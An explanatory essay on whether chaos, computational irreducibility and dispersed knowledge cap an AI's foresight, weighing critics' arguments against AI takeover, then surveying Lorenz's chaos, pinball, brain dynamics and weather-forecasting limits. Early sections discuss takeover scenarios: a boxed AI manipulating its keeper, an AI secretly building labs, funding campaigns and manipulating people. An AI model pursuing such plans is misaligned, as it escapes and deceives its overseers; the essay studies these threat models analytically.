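# Chaos, computational irreducibility and dispersed knowledge as limits on an AI's strategic foresight

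## What is claimed about the limits of an AI's foresight?

Strategic foresight is the ability to predict the effects of one's actions far enough ahead to base a plan on those predictions. It is central to the debate over AI takeover, in which an AI or a group of AIs gains lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of that debate, counted "strategizing" among the abilities that could make a machine dangerous. Several critics have since argued that no mind, however intelligent, could plan a takeover far in advance, because too much of the world is unpredictable. They draw on physics, the theory of computation and economics. Their opponents mostly accept the science but dispute what the critics conclude from it.

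### A plan that hangs on one sentence

The critics' clearest target is a story about an AI kept in a "box", with no outlet except conversation. The AI makes a remark to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. That starts a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow, which ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson describe this story in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page they wrote for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They call such plans ridiculous, but admit that they found no written example and were relying on "oral tradition", and that few people base their worries on it.

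Still, the story is useful because it shows what long-range prediction would require. The AI acts once and can't observe or correct anything afterward, so it has to predict every step in advance, including how the keeper will take the remark, whom the keeper will meet, what that person will do next, and so on. Suppose the chain has fifty links and the AI is 90% sure of each one, given the one before. The plan then works about one time in 200. At 99% per link it works about 60% of the time, so the AI would need near-certainty about every tone of voice and chance meeting along the way. According to AI Impacts, some of those links would be impossible for any mind to predict.

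A plan that its maker revises at every step needs forecasts that hold only until the next correction. Engineers call this feedback control, which means steering a system by repeatedly measuring and correcting it. AI Impacts notes that cloud seeding can partly control the weather, but only if the people doing it adjust their inputs daily as the uncertainty grows. The takeover plans that Barak and Edelman have in mind in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) look more like this than like the boxed AI's remark. An AI might set up many companies to raise money, run political campaigns in several countries, or build laboratories in secret. All of these take a long time and offer many chances to reassess and change course.

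### The argument in premises

Put together from several writers, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. A takeover needs long-term planning.
2. Long-term planning needs prediction.
3. Prediction has a ceiling that no amount of intelligence can raise.
4. Humans are already near that ceiling.
5. So even a far more intelligent AI would gain little foresight over humans, and could not take over by out-planning them.

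*Limits of the Technological Singularity*, by the computer scientist Curry Guinn (2020), comes closest among published work to stating the whole argument. Guinn starts from the idea that cognition exists to predict the future and plan accordingly. He then argues that enormous gains in computing power yield only modest gains in prediction, and concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at prediction and planning.

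Other writers supply one premise each. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, also computer scientists, defend the first, that taking over the world requires planning across large scales of time, complexity and numbers of agents. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall 2017), a reply to Bostrom, is the fullest source for the link between planning and prediction. Benthall treats hacking and social manipulation as partly prediction problems, and proposes that becoming more intelligent in some domain partly means predicting it better.

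Benthall's ceiling, though, comes from hardware and data rather than chaos. An agent that rewrites only its own code can at best make its calculations perfectly accurate and run them as fast as its hardware allows. To improve further, it has to get better hardware or data from the outside world. This constrains an AI improving itself in isolation much more than one that can rent computers and collect data, and Benthall accepts that the cost of doing so depends on the environment.

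In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think most of the remaining error in both tasks is unavoidable and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, which they attribute to human slowness.

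*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the critics' case fails without this fourth premise. The remaining argument is that chaos is common, plans need prediction and chaotic systems defy prediction, so a superintelligence is impossible. The same reasoning would imply that humans are impossible, yet humans exist and carry out plans. The essay concludes that the critics must also claim that people have already found nearly all the regularity in the world. The limit on foresight has to be high enough to allow everything humans have done and will do, but low enough to leave an AI almost no room to do better.

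### Where the ceiling is supposed to come from

The critics cite chaos, computational irreducibility and dispersed knowledge as obstacles to an AI's foresight. A chaotic system is deterministic, but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so a forecast from slightly inaccurate measurements eventually fails. Guinn, the AI Impacts writers, and Barak and Edelman all rely on chaos. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running it. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a magazine review of a book on AI risk, attributes this property to markets, societies and ecosystems. Dispersed knowledge consists of facts about particular times and places that are scattered among many people and that nobody ever collects. The economist F. A. Hayek used it to argue against central planning, and the Foundation for Economic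 Education's *Fear Not Malevolent AI Robots* (2016) uses it to argue against takeover scenarios.

How firm each of these limits is depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and was therefore uncertain of nothing. In his picture, enough knowledge would remove all uncertainty. In response, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) lists several sources of uncertainty. Instruments have finite precision, theories fail outside the conditions in which people have tested them, computer calculations carry rounding errors, and outside forces disturb the system being predicted. More knowledge or care would reduce much of this uncertainty. But heat keeps atoms in random motion, and quantum mechanics rules out perfectly precise measurement.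 If a chaotic system amplifies that atomic noise enough to matter, no mind could have forecast the result. Irreducible error is the part of a forecaster's error that no available information or reasoning could remove.

Chaos fed by atomic noise is the clearest example of uncertainty that nothing would remove. Dispersed knowledge is a less absolute limit, since someone holds each of the facts, and how many of them an AI could gather is an open question. With an irreducible process, a planner could know the rules and the starting state exactly and still have no shortcut to the outcome.

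In practice, it is often hard to tell which kind of uncertainty one faces. AI Impacts points out that volcanoes usually give warning signs before they erupt, while earthquakes are harder to predict. One reason is that conditions inside a fault are difficult to measure, which better instruments might change. Another is that the slow movement of the Earth's mantle interacts with the much faster breaking of rock, and it is less obvious that any instrument would help with that.

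Even a long record of human failure is weak evidence that an AI could do no better. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of protein structure prediction, where human methods levelled off at around 40% accuracy, well below what was possible, before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The example doesn't show that elections are predictable, because a protein's shape is a stable physical fact and the result of an election years away is not.

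### Headroom in three games

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. AI Impacts illustrates it with three games.

An AI has no room to outperform people at tic-tac-toe, because most people learn as children how to force a draw, and even a superintelligence could do no better against a careful player. Chess leaves plenty of room. The best program has been stronger than the best human since 1997, and Barak and Edelman observe that top players can no longer compete meaningfully with software on an ordinary laptop. In pinball, neither a person nor a superintelligence can plan the next shot once the ball has bounced more than a few times, because any error in the estimate of its position grows about fivefold with every bounce, according to AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. An AI can therefore have little room to outperform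 people either because a task is easy or because it is impossibly hard, and the critics' argument depends on the affairs of nations and companies being like pinball.

But the pinball case supports the critics less than it seems to, because a limit on prediction limits success only where success depends on what nobody can predict. Almost no improvement is possible in predicting the ball's position after several bounces. A machine may still be able to score a fair amount better than a person, since it could react faster or aim its shots away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

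Extra thinking can bring diminishing returns even when there is plenty of room to improve. Guinn had the chess engine Stockfish play itself to produce 100 half-finished games, then let it search more and more positions for the best next move. The early increases helped a lot. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling of the search changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. Guinn reads this as a warning against expecting too much from computing power, which seems fair. But Guinn also concedes that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games.

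### Three claims that often run together

That concession matters because the debate tends to mix up three claims:

- No mind can predict everything.
- The best possible mind would predict little better than humans do.
- An AI could not defeat humans.

The claim that no mind can predict everything is about as secure as any in this subject, but it implies very little about the other two claims. A chess engine is not omniscient, even about chess, yet it beats every human. A LessWrong commenter similarly objected that the title of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* denies omniscience while its opening paragraph questions whether there is ample headroom above humans, and that one can accept the title and still believe in the headroom. Heninger and Johnson would partly agree, since they write that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample headroom and that some others have ceilings.

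Even if the best possible mind were only slightly better at prediction, humans would not necessarily be safe. Guinn's chess player has a small edge on each move and wins most of the games. An AI might also have advantages other than foresight, such as speed or numbers. However, an AI with superb foresight could still lose because it controlled too little of the physical world.

FEE's article argues that, because of chaos and quantum randomness, even an omniscient AI could not work out the weather for the day after tomorrow, "much less how to dominate a race of sentient beings". The weather example is wrong, because forecasts are useful for about ten days. The article also moves from weather to domination without comparing the AI with humans.

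### What each reply denies

Hardly anyone disputes that prediction has limits (3). One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* doubts that any physical system would look chaotic to every possible observer, but another gives the standard answer that imperfect knowledge of the starting state is enough to ruin a forecast, even with perfect understanding of the laws. The better-founded doubts are about how widely these limits apply, and they come from people who argue for them. AI Impacts grants that it is hard to prove whether messy systems with many variables are chaotic, and that people can sometimes engineer a system to remove the chaos or control which pattern it takes.

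The premise that humans are near the ceiling (4) draws much more criticism. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* and *AI Is Not Normal Technology* both deny it, arguing that nobody can know how much regularity people have yet to find. AI Impacts is also sceptical. It takes Barak and Edelman's reasoning to show that the gap in skill may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero. AI systems have already improved at forecasting, one of the two areas that Narayanan and Kapoor picked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares them with superforecasters, people whose forecasts have been among the most accurate in tournaments.

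Another reply concerns the premise that a takeover needs long-term planning (1). A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* imagines an AI that can do the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each working at a hundred times human speed, and that has robot bodies around the world. Such an AI would not be omniscient, but it is hard to believe that its chances against humanity would depend on forecasting years ahead.

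One objection to premise (2), that planning needs prediction, is that control can replace much of that prediction. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a rod hanging from another rod, which swings chaotically when left alone but can be kept upright by shaking its support at a high enough frequency. Commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* add that people cope with weather largely by preparing for whatever comes, and that a competent planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. One of them cautions that control of a chaotic system lasts only as long as the intervention does. An AI running a company can keep intervening, unlike one that can do nothing more after speaking its one sentence.

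## How does chaos limit prediction?

A chaotic system is deterministic, so identical starting states always lead to the same outcome. A forecaster who knew the starting state exactly could in principle predict everything that followed. But no measurement is exact, and chaos makes even tiny errors grow exponentially.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a simple example in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963). It starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly applies one rule. If the number is below one half, the rule doubles it. If the number is above one half, the rule doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. Starting from 0.2, the sequence alternates between 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from 0.201, it runs 0.402, 0.804, 0.392, 0.784. The gap between the two sequences doubles at every step, and by the ninth step the numbers are 0.4 and 0.912. So someone who measured the starting number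 to within a thousandth can predict almost nothing about the number nine steps later. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only ten steps.

### The horizon formula

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Call the starting error δ and the growth rate λ. After a time t the error is about δ multiplied by e^(λt). If Δ is the size of error that makes a forecast useless, the forecast fails at the time

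T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

T is the predictability horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. The formula is an approximation, because errors grow faster in some states than in others and their growth slows once they are large.

In a chaotic system, the length of a forecast grows with the logarithm of the precision of the starting measurements. Cutting the starting error to a tenth adds about 2.3 Lyapunov times to the forecast, and adding the same amount again requires another tenfold improvement in precision.

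In *Indeterminism and classical mechanics* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Givental uses an asteroid to show how little a forecast can gain from greater precision. Suppose astronomers know the asteroid's position to within 1,000 km, and this error grows to the distance between the Earth and the Sun within ten years. If they could instead measure the position to within 10^-35 metres, the Planck length, below which physicists think distance loses its meaning, their precision would improve by a factor of 10^41. Their forecast would still fail in less than a hundred years, after lasting only about nine times as long as before.

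How much chaos matters to a planner depends on the Lyapunov time. AI Impacts thinks the churning of the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but with a Lyapunov time of at least 100,000 years, so the chaos doesn't limit any forecast people care about. With a Lyapunov time of one second, a one-minute forecast would need a starting error about 10^26 times smaller than the largest acceptable final error.

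### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) works through the example of a pinball bouncing without friction among three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, arranged in a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. If the ball strikes a disk slightly to one side of the expected point, the curved surface faces a slightly different way, so the ball leaves at a slightly different angle. By the time it reaches the next disk, the error in its position has grown by a factor of at least 2 × 5/2, or five.

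After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. An initial error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, has become 2.4 cm. This is more than a disk's radius, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disk could miss it. A player who placed the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, would add between eight and nine bounces.

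Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit in principle on precision, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which nobody can know both the position and the velocity of an object exactly. This overstates the quantum limit, because quantum uncertainty shrinks as objects get heavier. Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips, in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012), calculate that for colliding billiard balls it is about 5 × 10^-17 metres, some two million times smaller than an atom. Starting from that error, Heninger's pinball would stay predictable for about 21 bounces, only nine more than with atomic precision, so the correction barely helps the forecaster. Atomic precision is better understood as an engineering limit, since the ball and the disks are made of jostling atoms.

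In real billiards, quantum uncertainty limits prediction sooner. The balls in Albrecht and Phillips' calculation travel about a metre between collisions, so each collision multiplies the error by about 70. After eight collisions, quantum uncertainty is large enough to affect which ball gets hit next. For molecules of air, one collision is enough. Albrecht and Phillips also trace the outcome of a coin toss to quantum noise. The nerves that trigger the toss have a timing error of about a millisecond, which they attribute to the random motion of molecules in the nerve cells. This error changes how far the coin turns by about half a turn. Albrecht and Phillips acknowledge that they left out many details and offer this only as a plausibility argument.

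This kind of limit depends on when the forecast is made. A commenter on AI Impacts' pinball essay points out that a coin toss can be pure chance to a person but predictable to a robot that watches the coin with a high-speed camera. This is compatible with the quantum argument. Perhaps no mind could predict the result before the tosser's nerves fire, but once the coin is in the air, a good enough instrument can measure its speed and spin, and the forecaster can make a new forecast that starts with only a small error.

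### Why weather is worse than pinball

The main example in Lorenz's 1963 paper was a set of three equations for convection, the motion of a fluid heated from below. The computed solution never settled into a repeating pattern. Lorenz showed that any system that stays within fixed bounds and never repeats must be unstable, meaning that small differences in its state grow, which limits prediction. Such a system must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow nearly the same path as the first time and go on repeating itself.

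Lorenz concluded that predicting the weather far enough ahead is "impossible by any method, unless the present conditions are known exactly". He didn't establish how far ahead that was, and it could be "a few days or a few centuries".

Lorenz's 1963 equations allow a forecast of any length if the initial state is known precisely enough. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz proposed a stricter limit for fluids that move on many scales at once, as the atmosphere does. Two states that differ by a tiny error become as different as two states picked at random within a finite time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". The climate physicist Tim Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024).

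Small errors can spoil the forecast for a large weather system because small motions change faster than large ones. A storm system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, the clouds contain eddies, and those contain smaller eddies. In *Predictability* (1972), the talk that gave the butterfly effect its name, Lorenz estimated that errors in the large patterns double in about three days, while errors in the positions of individual clouds double in hours or less. An error in the smallest eddies soon spoils the forecast for eddies twice their size, and so on up to the storm itself.

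A short sum gives the time this takes. In the standard theory of turbulence, due to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, the speed of an eddy is proportional to the cube root of its size. Its turnover time, which is its size divided by its speed, is then proportional to its size to the power 2/3. Halving the size multiplies the turnover time by 2^(-2/3), or about 0.63. Suppose that an error needs roughly one turnover time to spread from one size of eddy to the next. If τ is the turnover time of the largest eddy, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the top after

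τ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ

The first five terms make up 90% of the total and the first ten make up 99%. Measuring smaller and smaller eddies therefore extends the forecast by less each time, and even infinitely many improvements would give a horizon of only 2.7 turnover times. But in pinball, every extra digit of precision adds the same number of bounces to the forecast. Palmer does the sum for eddies with a simpler ratio of one half. With that ratio, a weather model that forecasts seven days ahead would reach ten and a half days if its grid became twice as fine, and could never get beyond fourteen.

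In real air, unlike in the ideal case, viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so the sum stops there and the ordinary horizon formula applies. But the Lyapunov time at that scale is around a second, so further precision extends the forecast by only seconds.

The result depends on small eddies being much faster than large ones, and critics of Lorenz's model have focused on this point. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* gives the main objection, that Lorenz combined equations for two-dimensional flow with the energy distribution of ordinary turbulence. In truly two-dimensional turbulence, small eddies can take about as long to turn over as large ones, so the terms of the sum need not shrink. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) finds that in two dimensions, interactions among many small motions can even make the large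 ones more predictable. *One Saddle Point and Two Types of Sensitivities* notes that the 1969 model is linear and warns against treating either of Lorenz's models on its own as proof of a universal two-week limit.

In practice, many forecasts may fail because of errors in the broadest weather features, before errors in the smallest eddies have had time to spread to larger scales. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggested this after finding that the largest starting errors in simulations of two winter storms were in the broadest features. In 1972, Lorenz similarly blamed forecast errors at the time mainly on gaps in the observation of large patterns and on imperfect models. So the finite horizon is well supported for three-dimensional turbulence, but forecasters have to find its length for the weather by experiment.

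In 2024 Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether a finite horizon follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids.

Recent work on "spontaneous stochasticity" extends Lorenz's idea to the limit where viscosity and the starting error both shrink toward zero. In spontaneous stochasticity, the possible outcomes stay spread over a wide range instead of narrowing to one, so a fluid with deterministic laws behaves as if it were random. Bandak and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that Palmer cites, argue from simplified models that the random motion of molecules is enough to cause this. In their account, one can predict the spread of outcomes but not which outcome will occur.

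### What chaos leaves predictable

Averages are often predictable even when individual events are not. Lorenz held that a flap of a butterfly's wings is as likely to prevent a tornado as to start one, so over the years such small disturbances change the order in which tornadoes come but leave their number about the same. Weekly rainfall or average temperature may also be predictable further ahead than the weather on a given day. Givental calculates that the path of a single air molecule loses all physical meaning within about a hundred-millionth of a second, yet the temperature and pressure of a room are easy to forecast. Describing a system by summary variables like these is called coarse-graining. It is enough for many plans; an insurer, for example, can run a profitable business without knowing which houses will burn down.

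A forecaster can also know the range of possible states. The numbers in Lorenz's doubling rule always stay between 0 and 1, and a forecaster can rule out snow in Texas next July without a weather model. Within that range, predictability depends on the starting state. Palmer uses Lorenz's 1963 equations to show that errors hardly grow from some states, while from others the forecast is soon worthless.

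Many systems aren't chaotic. In regular motion, such as a planet's steady orbit, an error grows only in proportion to time. Good pinball players win by keeping the ball in the parts of the table where its path is predictable.

AI Impacts notes that in some chaotic systems, even statistics such as averages shift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Past averages are then a poor guide, and a planner may not find out until the averages have changed.

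### Chaos in brains

A takeover plan would have to deal with people, so it matters whether people are chaotic. In AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), Heninger and Johnson collected experiments on nervous systems at several scales. Single neurons from sea slugs and lobsters can fire regularly or chaotically. In a network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about the network's state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

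One of the clearest experiments used flashes of light on the retinas of salamanders and humans. Below 9 flashes a second, the retina responded the same way to each flash. Above 9, its response repeated only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15, the response became chaotic. In rabbits, the neurons that process smell normally fire chaotically but switch to a regular rhythm when the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned.

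The evidence for chaos in whole brains is mixed. During an epileptic seizure, electrical recordings from the scalp are clearly chaotic, and uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether the irregular signals in ordinary brain activity come from chaos or noise. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* describes the critical brain hypothesis, which holds that a healthy brain stays near the boundary between order and disorder, and that too much disorder would resemble sedation and too much order a seizure.

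Atomic noise can affect what a person does only if chaos amplifies small disturbances at every scale from atoms up to behaviour, so that they don't average out somewhere in between. Computer circuits are designed to prevent this amplification by forcing each bit to be either 0 or 1. AI Impacts thinks that amplification at every scale probably does happen in some parts of the brain in some circumstances, but says that this is hard to show.

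If there is chaos in the brain, even the most accurate simulation of someone's brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second, at least in the chaotic parts. An AI then could not test a thousand arguments on a simulated person and use the one that worked. AI Impacts adds that a detailed weather model does worse than historical averages beyond the prediction horizon. It suspects that the same is true of detailed models of people, so rules of thumb about human behaviour may be the best tools available to any mind. It concludes that the limit on manipulation may be fairly low, but it had not yet made what it calls the obvious check of how well people can brainwash one another.

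Commenters on LessWrong found this unconvincing. One replied that people are easy to manipulate and that plenty of ordinary humans are already good at it. Another accepted that chaos prevents anyone from forecasting a person's exact thoughts days ahead, but said it would be crazy to expect such a forecast. These objections seem right. Chaos rules out the most exact kind of manipulation, but the familiar kinds don't require simulating the victim's neurons. A con artist relies on common weaknesses, watches how the victim reacts, and moves on to someone else if the trick fails.

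A third commenter found the idea somewhat reassuring. If chaos in the mind wears away an outside influence, which the commenter called "a big if", an AI would have to keep renewing that influence, and a person could recover by spending time out of the AI's reach.

AI Impacts lists reasons why people are often predictable. The relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic at the time, or the chaos may have stable statistics. People can also predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because their brains are alike. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes 3 to 12 days of continuous recording from inside the brains of twenty people as they talked, slept and used their phones and computers. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted behaviour, and changes in behaviour came with short bursts of chaotic activity. A person may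 therefore be fairly predictable for hours at a time but much less so when switching activities.

### Are societies chaotic?

The evidence that societies are chaotic in the strict sense is weak. To demonstrate chaos, researchers need either equations good enough to run from two nearly identical starting points, or a record long enough to contain two nearly identical states, so they can compare what followed each. Lorenz suggested that, if all else failed, one could wait for the atmosphere to nearly repeat an earlier state. Historians have no such near-repeat of the world of 1914, for example, to compare with the original.

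AI Impacts discusses chaos in societies in a few paragraphs and says it has little expertise in the subject. Its best example is road traffic, which engineers can model as a fluid and which can vary chaotically. Some studies also report chaos in financial markets, but AI Impacts is sceptical of them. Markets have so many variables that chaos and noise look alike, and traders who found a pattern would exploit it until it disappeared. AI Impacts leaves it to historians to argue about whether a single person can have a lasting effect on history.

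Nobody has measured a Lyapunov time for a society, so the horizon formula can't show how far ahead an election or a war is predictable. Societies may still be as hard to predict as chaotic systems, for other reasons. Chaotic processes also disturb them, as when a storm delays an invasion or a leader wavers over a close decision. It is unclear how often societies amplify such disturbances rather than absorb them. Little usually changes when an official falls ill, because a deputy does the work, but the death of a king without an heir can lead to civil war.

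## What has more computing power bought in weather forecasting?

Weather forecasting has the longest measured record of how much computing power and data can improve predictions of a chaotic system. Forecasters have used computers since the 1950s, and every day they compare their predictions with the weather that followed. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes this daily check as a fundamental advantage over many other sciences, because researchers can see which changes to a forecasting system help.

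Useful forecasts now reach about ten days ahead. Each extra day has come with roughly a hundredfold increase in computing power, and by most estimates, only a few more are possible. Machine learning has greatly reduced the computing power needed to make a forecast and has reopened the debate about where the limit lies.

### How a forecast is made

A forecast starts with observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources. By 2015, forecasting centres used about ten million observations a day.

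These observations contain errors and leave gaps, so forecasters have to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the leading systems, starts with its previous short-range forecast, which gives a rough picture of the present. It compares that forecast with the observations over several hours, then adjusts the starting state until the simulated weather fits them as well as possible. In 2015 this took about 100 rounds of calculation over a 12-hour window. The method, called 4D-Var, took more than ten years to develop, and ECMWF has used it since 1997.

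To simulate the weather, the computer then divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of motion, heat and gases to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation from each new state. ECMWF's most detailed model in 2015 had two million columns of air, each about 16 km across, and took 1,440 ten-minute steps to forecast ten days ahead. A grid that coarse can't represent individual small clouds, so modellers add formulas for the average effect of clouds and other small processes.

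More computing power also lets forecasters run an ensemble, a set of simulations from slightly different starts. ECMWF ran 50, on a coarser grid. The different starts reflect uncertainty in the observations, and small changes to the physics reflect the model's flaws. If 35 of the 50 runs bring rain to London on Thursday, the chance of rain is about 70%. The runs stay close together when the atmosphere is predictable and spread out when it isn't, so forecasters also learn how far to trust each forecast.

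### A day per decade

In 1950, researchers in Princeton made the first computer forecasts, though only of weather that had already happened. A group in Stockholm made the first real-time forecasts in 1954. According to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020), computers could not solve the full equations until the 1970s, and forecasts for more than one day ahead were still of doubtful use around 1970.

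Since about 1980, weather forecasts have reached roughly one day further ahead per decade at the same accuracy. Forecasters usually measure accuracy by the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from normal conditions about 5 km up, and they call a forecast useful while this correlation stays above 60%. ThatsMaths' *Joining Forces to Improve Weather Forecasts* (2024) reports that seven-day forecasts had become about as accurate as five-day forecasts were in 2000 and three-day forecasts were in 1980.

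Forecasts have also become more accurate at ranges that were already useful. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, note that five-day predictions of an Atlantic hurricane's position had smaller errors in 2016 than two-day predictions had in 1990. For someone deciding whether to evacuate a city, that improvement may be more useful than a vague two-week forecast.

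Bauer and his co-authors estimate that computing power has grown about tenfold every five years since the 1980s. Over thirty years, that is a millionfold increase. Forecast range grew by about three days over the same period, or about one day for each hundredfold increase in computing power.

Finer grids are one reason better forecasts need so much more computing. Halving the width of the cells requires four times as many columns and usually time steps half as long, so the computer does eight times as much work. A hundredfold increase in computing therefore allows a grid less than five times finer, even if none of it goes to larger ensembles or better estimates of the starting state.

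A hundredfold increase in computing would probably have extended useful forecasts by less than a day by itself, since observations and models also improved over the same decades. Bauer and colleagues say the contributions are difficult to separate. For example, a more accurate model makes it easier to use observations, and more observations improve the forecast.

Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere give some idea of how much data matters. It has fewer weather stations than the Northern Hemisphere, and for years its forecasts were clearly worse, although the same models and computers produced both. The gap nearly closed around 1999, which Bauer and his co-authors attribute to better use of satellite data through methods such as 4D-Var. The data made a large difference only once researchers had a method for using it and computers fast enough to run that method.

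Gaps in the data can also spoil a forecast on the other side of the world. In February 2014, a six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong. Researchers traced much of the error to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they forced the simulation to follow the best estimate of the actual weather in that area, the error over Europe fell by about half. A faster computer could not have supplied the missing measurements.

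### How much room is left

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much forecasts could still improve by asking how far ahead they would remain useful if forecasters knew the starting state almost perfectly. They ran ECMWF's 9 km model from six dates, three in winter and three in summer. One set of ensembles started with errors typical of real forecasts, and another with errors a tenth as large. They isolated the effect of the starting errors by comparing the runs mainly with one another, which treats the model as perfect.

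With realistic starting errors, forecasts were useful for about ten days. With errors a tenth as large, they were useful for 13 to 15 days. Zhang and his co-authors estimate the gains as follows:

| Cut in starting error | Extra days of forecast |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 1 |
| 50% | about 2 |
| 90% | 3 to 5 |

If every halving of the error bought two days, a tenfold cut would buy more than six. It buys less because small errors grow faster than large ones. Zhang and his co-authors describe this with an equation for the error ε, measured as a share of its maximum:

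dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here a is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and b represents new error spreading up from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms. If b were zero, forecasters could extend the forecast as far as they liked by making the starting error smaller. If b is above zero, the error grows even from a start of ε = 0, and it reaches any chosen level E after

T = ln[(aE + b) / (b(1 − E))] / (a + b)

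This time is finite, a limit Lorenz proposed in 1969. Zhang and his co-authors put a starting error of one part in ten billion into the equation and got almost the same result as with the tenfold cut. They conclude that further improvements might add only hours or even minutes.

The forecasting limit is shorter for smaller weather systems. It is less than three days for features under 200 km across, less than five days for those under 400 km and less than ten days for those under 1,000 km. Averages can be predicted further ahead. Bauer and his co-authors put the limit at about a month for large weather patterns and about a season for unusual conditions in the global circulation.

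Six starting dates make a small sample, and the result depends on the model, but a single pair of runs with an American model on a 3 km grid gave similar error growth. The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the methods, and *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) restated the gain as five days at best. Other simulations have put the limit at around 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. The estimates differ by days, but none of the simulations suggests that better measurements would allow a detailed forecast three months ahead.

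If the limit is about two weeks and progress continues at a day per decade, forecasts can keep improving for about four more decades. After seventy years of work with some of the world's largest computers, forecasters are still well short of that limit.

### What machine learning changed

Since about 2022, neural networks that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics have changed how much computing a forecast takes. Most of them train on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather and learn to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours later, usually between 6 and 24. They then feed each prediction back in to get the next one.

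Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the best operational physics system on 90% of 1,380 measures in 2023 and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026). Learned models have since become standard tools. Ruggieri's interview with ECMWF's Peter Dueben, *Meteo, l'intelligenza artificiale sta riscrivendo la meteorologia* (2026), reports that they have matched and overtaken physics models at medium range. ECMWF runs its own learned model, AIFS, and announced experimental learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026).

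*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a learned model, once trained, can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics model. ECMWF's *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026) describes a pilot project that lets public institutions run forecasts on machines similar to desktop computers. At the historical rate, a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power would go with about two extra days of forecast range. Learned models have achieved a speedup of that size without a similar gain in range, which suggests that computing power was no longer the main constraint.

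Learned models still depend heavily on the older system. Physics models helped to reconstruct the past weather that learned models train on, and 4D-Var or a similar method usually provides their starting state. ECMWF is trying to remove the need for that separate starting state. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that predicts the weather directly from observations, which the centre is now bringing into real-time use.

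The gains came from more than larger networks. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* that training methods, the measure of error used in training and the variety of data matter at least as much as the design of the network.

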